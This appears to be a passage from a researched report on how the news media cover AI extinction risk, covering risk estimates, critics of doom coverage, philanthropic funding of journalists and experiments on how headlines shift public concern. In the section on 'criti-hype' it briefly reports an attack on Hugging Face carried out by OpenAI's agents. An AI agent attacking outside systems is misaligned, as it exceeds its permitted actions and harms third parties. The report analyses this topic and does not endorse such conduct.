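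| Superforecasters | 0.38% | Until 2100 | Extinction caused by AI |

Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, gave their figure in a 2022 forecasting tournament. AI specialists in the same tournament gave about 3 per cent. AI accounts for about 3 of the 5 percentage points in the Metaculus users' estimate.

The word "catastrophe" causes similar confusion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within about five years. Such an outcome could be a million deaths or a $100 billion financial loss, both far short of extinction, but the word "catastrophic" makes the finding sound even worse than Hubinger's estimate.

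The answers reporters get also depend on whom they ask. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews with current and former employees of AI companies, including Irving. SMARTmania told its readers that Palisade had found the interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams were overrepresented, as Palisade admits. An audience that chose to attend a talk can be even more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience whose median estimate was around 50 per cent before the event. The audience answered a question adapted from one to which AI researchers had given a median of 5 per cent.

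A reporter who checked Hubinger's number with a chatbot would probably have got a similar answer. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports putting the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10.0 per cent, and the answers varied far less than those of human experts. The models may simply be repeating the figure, since they were trained on overlapping collections of text in which people often mention 10 per cent.

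### Too credulous or too dismissive?

Critics of the coverage make two nearly opposite complaints. One is that reporters amplify predictions of doom without asking for evidence. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) accused the press of letting the technology industry talk it into "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish" on the word of a researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic. He thought the story suited news organisations because it brought clicks without challenging the powerful.

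Bode had reason to ask for more evidence, but he misdescribed Coxon's claim. He wrote that Coxon's main concern was that software "has gone sentient" and was contemplating killing everyone. Coxon's warning was about future systems and did not depend on their being conscious. Bode blamed reporters for a science-fiction version of the warning that was partly his own.

Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains more precisely that journalists hardly questioned where the claims came from and assumed that people who build AI must know best. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied "Wow. Oh my god." The obvious next question was how Hinton would arrive at a number. The linguist Emily Bender, another of the DAIR critics, complained that the news either ignored critical voices or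 put them in a "sceptics box".

Weiss-Blatt's main criticism, made in Freethink, is that reporters seldom explain how much the warnings have been shaped by effective altruism and the rationalist movement, an overlapping community founded around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. To show why editors like such stories, she cites a Guardian journalist who reported that an article on AI's worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as one on the best cases. But a warning's origins can't settle whether it is true, and the AI Impacts surveys found concern among researchers well outside these movements.

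The psychologist Gary Marcus made a related complaint in *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation* (2019), criticising reporters for repeating laboratories' exaggerated accounts of their own systems. He wanted them to ask what a system had actually done and how far the result would carry over to other tasks. These questions are as useful for frightening claims as for optimistic ones. Marcus also signed the pause letter, so people who distrust AI hype can still take the dangers seriously.

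The opposite complaint is that the press spent years mocking or ignoring a danger that many experts took seriously. Some tabloids called the Cambridge centre "Terminator studies", and in 2023 people in the White House press room laughed at Yudkowsky's warning. A decade ago, O'Connell spent months with people who believed in the danger to research a book published in 2017. He "didn't buy it", and was more interested in the believers as examples of how rationalism can turn into a kind of madness. He now accepts that their ideas are no longer fringe. The Bloomberg article *Will we all die from AI?*, which the Greek site Insider translated, says that for most of the past two years the "doomers" had seemed to be losing the argument.

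AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, so reporters could have found out that concern was widespread among them. But the surveys only partly support the people who gave the warnings. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents to what extent people's concerns about AI's future risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research. About 55 per cent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Many AI researchers evidently think that the danger is real but that the public misunderstands it.

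Both complaints are partly right. Reporters more often failed to take the warning seriously before 2023, and more often failed to question it in September 2026. After both the laughter in the White House and the "Wow" on *Newsnight*, nobody asked how AI could kill everyone.

### How should reporters handle a forecast nobody can test?

In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, the Irish Times columnist Hugh Linehan (2026) asked what readers are supposed to do with all this. According to the summary under the headline, media coverage "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers". Readers can't check the mathematics of AI for themselves, so they normally rely on experts, but on this subject experts' estimates of the risk range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99 per cent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

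Journalists also can't easily tell who the experts are. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many people highly skilled in building AI know little about the main ideas in AI safety. Sceptics may not have studied the arguments, but the specialists' greater concern may also partly reflect who chooses the subject, because people who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, Singal observes that some smart people take the claim of existential risk seriously and others call it hysterical nonsense. In *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate*, a columnist for the Irish trade publication TechCentral.ie reports seeing no convincing evidence that AI will wipe out life, but adds, "I don't work in AI."

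Giving each side equal space is only a partial solution. The news site Zeteo published a pair of essays on the threat from AI. Nate Soares argued that the threat was real, while the technology critic Paris Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, urged readers to distrust the industry's motives. Readers got both arguments at full length, which is more than most news stories offer, but they still had to decide which facts were in dispute.

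The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses, not facts. The reminder is useful, but governments and insurers regularly act on guesses, so reporters can't leave them out. Reporters can say who made the guess, what outcome it covers, by when and on what conditions. They should also indicate how widely other estimates vary.

A newspaper can report one person's estimate of the risk, identify it as a personal judgement and compare it with other forecasts in under 60 words. It could have written: "Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone in the next ten years at more than 10 per cent. This is his personal judgement. In a 2022 study, people with a good record of forecasting other events put the chance by 2100 at less than half of 1 per cent." In one more sentence, the reporter could add that success at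 predicting elections or wars a few months ahead may not carry over to forecasts for the rest of the century.

The Bloomberg article says that nobody knows whether AI will kill us all, and that the next best answer is "probably not", with odds that are still worryingly high. It then describes the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks specialists, experienced forecasters and members of the public for specific predictions about AI and checks their accuracy over time. If a group was wrong about what AI could do by this year, readers have some reason to trust its longer-term forecasts less.

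Weiss-Blatt suggests that journalists ask who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds that person's work. She also wants them to quote people who provide evidence, and to avoid attributing human motives to AI or treating utopia and apocalypse as the only possible futures. These are sensible rules, but her questions about funding and beliefs should apply equally to people who say there is no danger.

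Reporters cannot verify Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent, because human survival to 2036 would be compatible with both that figure and one of 0.01 per cent. But experts who give odds usually make other claims that reporters can check. Hubinger, for example, admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A reporter can ask the company whether that is true, and ask again a year later.

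## Do companies, funders and lobbies shape the coverage?

Reporters depended on AI companies for news about AI long before executives began to talk about extinction. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of reporting in six mainstream British news outlets. A company's product, initiative or announcement prompted nearly 60 per cent of the articles. Industry supplied 33 per cent of the sources and universities 17 per cent. The coverage often repeated self-interested claims about AI's value and treated the technology as a private commercial matter, which left little room to discuss what governments should do.

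Quoting more academics would not necessarily have reduced industry's influence on the coverage. Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, took the 150 most-cited AI scholars in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States, and counted how often 114 news outlets had mentioned them since 1980. The 16 per cent of scholars with ties to industry received 64.8 per cent of the mentions, compared with 18.3 per cent of the academic citations. More than half of the 300 never appeared in the news.

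Convenience partly explains why reporters quote researchers with company ties. One technology journalist estimated getting at least one email a day mentioning AI, and few universities can match the companies' press offices. Reporters on deadline also return to people who speak well. Some admitted reusing quotations from other outlets, so a researcher who appears in one article is likely to appear in several more. But press attention may also lead to company ties, because companies like to hire academics who are already famous.

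Later research summarised by the Reuters Institute has mostly reached similar conclusions. A Canadian team found very few critical voices in established news outlets, and a review of 30 studies found that most coverage was favourable to AI and treated it as an economic subject. A comparison of Britain, China and India found that national priorities also shaped the reporting.

Most of this work predates ChatGPT, and it shows industry sources making the news more cheerful, not more frightening. But reporters' dependence on these sources can also spread alarm if the sources become alarmed. When the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic endorsed the extinction statement in 2023, they were already among the people reporters quoted most readily, so their motives matter in judging the coverage.

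### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Critics suspect AI executives of talking about extinction to advertise their products, or to win rules that large companies can afford to follow and small rivals cannot. In September 2026 Townhall, a conservative site, called fearmongering "a genius marketing tactic" for AI companies. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is economists' term for an industry bending regulation to its own benefit.

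In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, argued that many critics of technology companies accept the companies' boasts about what their technology can do without checking them, then warn that it will cause disaster. He called this "criti-hype", or critical hype. It benefits both sides, because the belief that a technology will change the world attracts investment for its makers and grants, readers and speaking invitations for its critics.

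Vinsel's criticism of "critical hype" applies only if the claims are exaggerated. It was fair for 2023 articles that predicted the end of humanity simply because a chatbot was fluent. It is weaker for reports of the attack on Hugging Face, because outside investigators examined what OpenAI's agents had done. Those reports can still be critical hype if they treat the attack as proof that a future system could kill everyone.

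Norbert Wiener, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky all warned of the danger without having an AI product to sell. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. This history does not fit the idea that companies invented the danger as advertising, though Altman may have found the belief useful since then.

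The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how sincere and selfish people can support the same law. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it removed their legal competitors. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and chief executives as the bootleggers. The comparison is helpful because it can hold even if nobody is lying. It also applies to Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies and would gain if governments did not regulate them.

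Some people have risked money to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, expecting to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. The company later let former employees keep their shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested. These decisions are good evidence that both men meant what they said, but we can't judge their former employers' sincerity from them.

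OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. But three weeks after he signed the extinction statement, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act, and in 2024 the company opposed California's SB 1047. If OpenAI wanted regulation in order to burden its rivals, it would probably have supported at least one of these laws, unless it wanted only rules it had helped write.

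The charge fits Anthropic better. It supports tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would hold back Chinese competitors, and in 2025 it endorsed another California AI safety bill, SB 53. But the bill's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so Anthropic was backing duties that would bind it but not start-ups. That is hard to reconcile with Sacks's complaint that Anthropic was using state laws to damage start-ups.

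### Who pays for the reporters?

Philanthropists worried about AI also pay for some of the journalism about it, mainly through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. According to the center's *Fellowship* page, fellows train for three months, then work as reporters in a newsroom for nine, and earn between $75,000 and $135,000 depending on experience and location. Past host newsrooms include TIME, CBS News and MIT Technology Review. The center had seven fellows in its 2024 group and 16 in the next, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

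The Tarbell Center has begun to fund newsrooms directly. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that it would spend the $10 million by the end of 2027. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, reported that the first grants were $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a podcast made with the American public broadcaster NPR, and $250,000 for NPR itself.

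Nearly all the recorded funding for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism comes from two donors. Manifund's entry for the center in a database of AI safety grants lists about $26 million since 2022. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave 89 per cent of it, and distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave another 8 per cent, and the Future of Life Institute gave $150,000, less than 1 per cent.

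The center does not accept donations from the leading AI companies. However, *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?*, a hostile newsletter article by Amuse on X, points out that Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic. It adds that Moskovitz and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake worth an estimated $500 million into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit personally from that part of their investment.

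Fellows answer to the host newsroom's editors, according to people familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge's parent company (Tani, 2025, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*). Cillian Crosson, who runs the center, told Tani that it "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Coefficient Giving also denied any involvement in coverage decisions. Its spokeswoman, Naina Bajekal, was previously TIME's executive editor.

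Newsrooms that keep editorial control still need to tell readers who is paying. In 2025 a fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofit groups that criticised it. One of the groups, the Future of Life Institute, had helped fund the fellow's salary through the center. OpenAI complained privately, and according to Tani it objected to the story's funding rather than its facts. NBC added a disclosure to the published story.

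A stronger criticism, which Amuse on X argues, is that the center doesn't need to tell reporters what to write if it chooses people who already agree with it. The author applied for a grant, was turned down, and says the same happened to every journalist he knows who is neutral or favourable towards AI. This is weak evidence, since he doesn't say how many people that was or how many applicants who were worried about AI the center also rejected. Newsrooms also interview candidates, so the center does not choose fellows alone.

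The Tarbell Center has a view about how important the subject is. It wanted AI reported with at least the urgency of climate change, and in an appeal for donations it listed journalists' scepticism about severe risks as one reason newsrooms would fail to cover AI urgently enough. Its recruiting language has become more neutral. It once sought applicants concerned about the risks of advanced AI, whereas *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* asks for people "thinking deeply about the implications" of the technology.

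The Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' work and found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. Most of its examples, though, were about present harms, such as deepfakes, cheating, the energy used by data centres and chatbots that encourage eating disorders. It also found a few favourable stories. The fellows wrote little about extinction, even if donors hoped for more. Other technology reporters also cover present harms, and the newspaper did not compare the fellows with them.

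In NPR's *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story is both tough* (2026), a few days after the center announced its grant, the network's AI editor, Brett Neely, said that Coxon's resignation had changed the pace of coverage more than its manner. He wanted his team to report on harms happening now and not only on whether somebody was building Skynet. These priorities suggest that his newsroom is not preoccupied with extinction, although he was describing his own work and a count of stories would be better evidence.

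### The dispute over TIME's cover

On 15 September 2026 TIME released a cover titled "The AI Tipping Point", dated 12 October. La Nación's *La impactante tapa de la revista Time sobre los avances* (2026) describes a nearly empty page with a chatbot window containing one question, "How dangerous are you?" The article inside, by Billy Perrigo, Harry Booth and Naomi Nix, began with Coxon's resignation.

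The same day, Jordan Schachtel, who runs the newsletter The Dossier, posted that the Tarbell Center funded two of the three reporters and that TIME had not disclosed it. Townhall repeated the accusation and named the two reporters as Booth and Perrigo. The Dossier had been attacking the center since at least June, when its *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* accused the center of buying frightening stories.

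The center does list Booth among the fellows it placed at TIME, but it is less clear whether the center was still paying him. In a memo on 31 August, TIME (2026) told its staff that Booth, who had joined in 2024, would become a staff writer. The memo did not mention the fellowship. A placement can last an extra year, and the center sometimes pays for it, so its payments to Booth may have ended long before the cover or only shortly before it.

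The case against Perrigo is much weaker. Townhall offered only Schachtel's post as evidence, and Perrigo is not on the center's published list of fellows, although that list is incomplete. He also revealed OpenAI's lobbying over the European AI Act, which is relevant to his record but doesn't show who funded him.

TIME has apparently not answered the accusation in public. Crosson's general statements about independence do not address this article. Crosson told Fox News in August, according to Amuse on X, that host newsrooms must disclose a fellowship on the reporter's author page. Few readers of a magazine article will visit that page, and the rule may not cover a former fellow.

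Under the Center for Public Integrity's *Gift Acceptance Policy*, a nonprofit newsroom discloses a funding relationship whenever a story mentions the funder. By that standard, NBC clearly owed its readers a disclosure. TIME's obligation depends on whether Booth was still receiving money from the center that funded the fellowship, and on how far the rule extends. The article discussed Anthropic, in which that center's main donors had invested, but not necessarily the donors themselves. A sentence about Booth's fellowship would still have been sensible and easy to add.

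### Did somebody organise Coxon's resignation?

Townhall documented several connections between Coxon and people who campaign on AI safety. In 2022 he received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's philanthropic organisations. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo, all prominent advocates, reposted his resignation thread within 15 minutes. Max Nadeau, who works on technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving, was the fourteenth person to repost it.

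Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates donors, thought this looked like a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to win support for Democratic regulation of AI. Townhall called the connections red flags but acknowledged that they did not necessarily disprove Coxon's claims.

Coxon planned some of the publicity, since he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive interview. The reposts suggest that he or his friends also alerted people in advance, because an account with almost no followers is rarely reposted by three well-known advocates within 15 minutes. But anyone hoping to draw attention to a resignation might tell a reporter and a few acquaintances, which requires no outside organiser or budget.

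The scholarship is little evidence of an organised campaign, because Coxon received it four years before he resigned and a year before he joined OpenAI, and Moskovitz's organisations fund a great many people in the field. Nobody has produced a message asking him to resign, a contract with a publicity firm or a payment near the time of the thread. Coxon denied on Fox News that he had worked with third parties, and no published evidence contradicts him. Even proof of a carefully organised campaign would not explain why former colleagues confirmed parts of his account.

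### What do the companies' own deals buy?

TIME's commercial ties to AI companies are larger than one reporter's fellowship. In June 2024 it signed a multi-year deal giving OpenAI access to its archive, according to TRT World's *Architects of AI chosen as Time’s 2025 'Person of the Year'* (2025). The magazine also runs AI conferences, and its August memo promoted a cover story based on "unprecedented access" to OpenAI. Marc Benioff bought TIME in 2018 and heads Salesforce, which invested in Anthropic in 2023. These interests favour different companies and give TIME reasons for both friendly and alarming coverage, so a critic could cite one of them to explain almost any cover.

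The Associated Press, the Financial Times and News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, have also licensed articles to OpenAI. Such payments give publishers a reason to avoid offending the company. They did not stop the Journal from publishing Coxon's accusations or the Financial Times from urging the world to take the executives' warnings seriously. An editor's decision not to commission an investigation would be much harder to detect.

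Publishers that are suing AI companies may well be more willing to run unflattering stories about them. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles, and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital filed a similar suit in April 2024. But stories about extinction would do little to help a copyright claim, and a halt to AI development could leave the defendants with less money to pay damages. The Times also has a financial interest in licensing, having agreed in 2025 to license its work to Amazon.

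AI companies also support some newsroom jobs. According to ProPublica, Microsoft and OpenAI back a programme that places AI engineers in 10 news organisations for two years. The Lenfest Institute and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation fund ProPublica's two posts. The engineers build tools rather than cover the companies, so the conflict of interest is less direct than it would be for a reporter. Foundations also fund critical reporting on AI that doesn't focus on extinction. The Pulitzer Center chose eight journalists for its 2025–2026 fellowships on holding AI to account.

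Far more money goes into politics. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, in February 2026. Townhall claimed that Moskovitz's network would spend over $1 billion that year on AI safety, policy and advocacy, though this figure combines research with lobbying. Political committees mostly buy advertisements and support candidates. They can affect the news indirectly, because a politician with a well-funded campaign is more likely to hold office and be quoted.

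### What would show influence?

A grant or a licensing deal shows that somebody could influence coverage. To find out whether anyone did, researchers would need to estimate what reporters would have written without the money. They could match Tarbell fellows with other AI reporters in the same newsrooms, then compare how often each group mentions extinction, which experts they quote and how many errors they make. For a licensing deal, they could compare how a publisher's stories about OpenAI changed after it signed with how stories changed over the same period at publishers that did not sign.

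Coverage of Jensen Huang in November illustrates the difficulty. Nvidia announced his resignation on 12 November, during a controversy over his private life and national security, and its board reinstated him on 23 November. Amuse on X found that four current Tarbell fellows had published articles about the affair in four outlets on 10 November. The shared date is weak evidence of coordination, because the New York Times had broken the story in October without any fellows on its byline, and reporters hired to cover AI would naturally write about the head of the largest AI chip maker. Another article hostile to the center, Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026), noted that the editor of the center's own publication, *Transformer*, had called for Huang to resign, but his opinion is not evidence that fellows elsewhere received instructions.

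Amuse on X had a better clue in the fellows' choice of sources. Two of the four quoted the same expert, whose foundation shares donors with the Tarbell Center. With only two articles, this could easily be chance or ordinary copying between reporters, which Brennen and colleagues had found years before the center existed. A useful test would be to check how often reporters without Tarbell funding quoted him in the same week.

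The argument about selection needs a different test, because a fellow who already feared AI may write the same stories after receiving the money as before. The center could let independent researchers compare accepted and rejected applicants, using their earlier articles to judge their ability and their attitude to AI. If equally good reporters were much less likely to be accepted when they were optimistic about the technology, the center could not rebut the criticism with assurances about editorial independence.

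## Does the coverage change what people think?

Headlines about extinction from AI make people slightly more worried about it, at least right after reading them. They don't seem to make people less worried about the harms AI is already causing. Polls are harder to interpret. American concern about extinction fell between 2023 and the end of 2024, then recovered in 2025. By September 2026 it was much higher than in 2023 among liberals, but no higher among conservatives.

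### The distraction argument

Many critics object to extinction stories mainly because they push aside other subjects, and less because they cause fear. Two days after Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Lennard (2026) described talk of existential risk as "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She found the timing suspicious because people of different politics were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms. She was also concerned about military uses of AI. She thought the executives' warnings were convenient whether or not they believed them.

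The argument starts from the fact that attention is limited. A newspaper has one front page, and a legislature passes only a few major laws in a session. Extinction is more dramatic than a biased hiring program, so it tends to take priority. Discrimination, working conditions and AI weapons then get less attention than they otherwise would, and the companies responsible face less pressure to change.

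Critics disagree about what the public should be discussing instead. In 2023 Alex Hanna and Emily Bender listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. On the right, The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* said policymakers should worry about civil rights and the use of AI in policing, not science fiction. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, published after Coxon's resignation, mentioned lost jobs and concentrated wealth, and complained that "no-one really cares about any of that".

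Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, has made a moral version of the argument. Belshaw quotes it in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She argued that low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people already face threats from AI. In her view, waiting for a danger that also threatens the most privileged person in the world implies that the threats to everyone else don't matter yet.

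Some institutions agree with the critics. An editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears about human survival must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, disinformation and child sexual exploitation material.

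If coverage of extinction distracts from AI's present harms, people who read it should become less concerned about those harms, and editors and lawmakers should spend less time on them. Present harms still received far more coverage than extinction between 2022 and 2024. The effect on readers is easier to test, because researchers can show different headlines to different people.

### An experiment with headlines

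*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and each sample was balanced for gender and political ideology.

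Participants in one group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Another group read about AI's immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times so that the quality of the writing would not vary by topic.

The first study asked people to rate how likely AI was to cause various problems "or be capable of causing" them. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up several judgements. They therefore added questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on people's ratings:

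| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
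| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference so large, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few would look significant by chance.

The extinction headlines modestly raised the rating for existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first study, they also made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, rather than distracting them from it. People in the third study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. They rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, which is surprising if they understood existential harm to mean the end of humanity.

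One result fits the distraction argument. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the adjusted P-value was just above the usual threshold for significance. The third study was larger and found no such fall. Its P-values imply that it could have missed a drop of up to about 0.2 points, but not one as large as 0.42. However, it recruited only Americans, so it doesn't quite rule out that British readers react differently.

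The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Emma Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Her summary is fair and more cautious than the paper's title.

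The experiments could not test the effect of limited news space. Participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, but an editor who puts a story about extinction on the front page has to leave another story off it. Readers whose newspaper replaces stories about discrimination with stories about extinction may become less concerned about discrimination because they read less about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leaves open the effects on institutions' agendas, research funding and regulators' attention.

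Lennard's complaint was mostly about these institutions, so the experiments do not refute it. But the week she published it provided a small counterexample, because the House of Representatives was still preparing to vote on household electricity costs while extinction was getting heavy news coverage.

### Before and after an article or video

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, tested real articles and videos. In April 2023 it recruited 350 American adults through Prolific and showed each of seven items to a different 50 of them. Before and after reading or watching, participants named three events that might cause human extinction within a century, estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

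The Economist's item, on how to stop AI "going rogue", made 52 per cent of its audience more aware of AI as a possible cause of extinction. The figure was 48 per cent for videos from CNN and CNBC and for Yudkowsky's TIME article, and about 30 per cent for two Fox News items. People's average estimate of the risk rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, most after Yudkowsky's article, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

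One of the Fox items, a video about the White House's response to fears of AI, raised concern less than any other item but still raised the average estimate of the risk by about 8 points.

The Observatory thought Fox might have done worse because fewer participants trusted it. Between 55 and 62 per cent did, compared with more than 80 per cent for The Economist, CNN, CNBC and TIME. That may be right, but with 50 people per item, the gap between 48 and 30 per cent is only nine people. The items also differed in length and content, and longer articles tended to have more effect.

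A bigger problem is that the Observatory had no control group and asked the same questions twice in one sitting. Someone who has just read about AI killing everyone will probably mention AI when asked to name three causes of extinction, whether or not the article was persuasive. Some participants must also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The Observatory also asked how people would vote on an AI moratorium and reported their answers in a separate post. Any increase in support would be open to the same doubts.

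Hoes and Gilardi avoided the problem of repeated questions by using a control group, but they too measured opinions just after people had finished reading. A change in opinion can fade within days, especially if the reader comes across a rebuttal. But months of headlines might build up an effect that five can't produce. A test that ends after a few minutes could therefore overstate the influence of a single article and understate that of a year's coverage.

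The Observatory's most useful finding comes from the answers participants gave before reading anything. In December 2022, about 6.9 per cent named AI among their three possible causes of extinction. In April 2023, 12.3 per cent of a new group did. (The Observatory called this growth of 178 per cent, but it is 78 per cent.) The pause letter had made news in the meantime, but so had ChatGPT, which at least 80 per cent of the April participants had heard of. People may have been responding to the warnings, to the chatbot, or to both.

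### Concern about extinction since 2023

Polls can track opinion over the years if the pollster keeps asking the same question. Our World in Data notes that such long-run data on AI are rare. The best series on extinction comes from the polling company YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

YouGov (2023) first asked 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023, days after the pause letter. YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs reported the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two for the following year:

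| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |

Concern did not rise between the series' two readings in 2023, although the year's biggest extinction stories, the 22-word statement and the Bletchley summit, came between them. This is some evidence against the idea that headlines drive opinion, but the series has no reading from before the pause letter, so it would not show an earlier jump. In Britain, YouGov had been asking about threats to human survival for six years, and its *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) found that the share who considered AI a top threat rose suddenly that year.

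The fall in concern by late 2024 fits the common impression that people had lost interest. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, says that after the warnings of 2023, "we moved on". But concern had returned to 43 per cent nine months before that was published, in a year when governments were playing down the subject. The six-point rise between March and June 2025 is only slightly more than chance could produce in polls of about 1,100 people.

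Worry about present harms increased in the same three months, so worry about extinction does not seem to have crowded it out. The share of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58 to 63 per cent, and concern about dependence on technology and loss of creativity rose by similar amounts. Most likely, people were becoming gloomier about AI in general. The share who expected its effects on society to be negative rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025. YouGov (2026) found 46 per cent in April 2026, so the rise had ended before the incidents of that summer.

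By September 2026 opinion was split along political lines, which the average does not show. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 per cent of liberals were concerned about extinction, up from 42 per cent in 2023. Among conservatives the figure was 44 per cent, compared with 45 per cent in 2023.

None of these questions measures agenda-setting, because a voter can be very concerned about extinction and still choose a candidate based on rent or health care. To detect it, pollsters would have to repeatedly ask voters to rank AI against such issues, and these pollsters did not.

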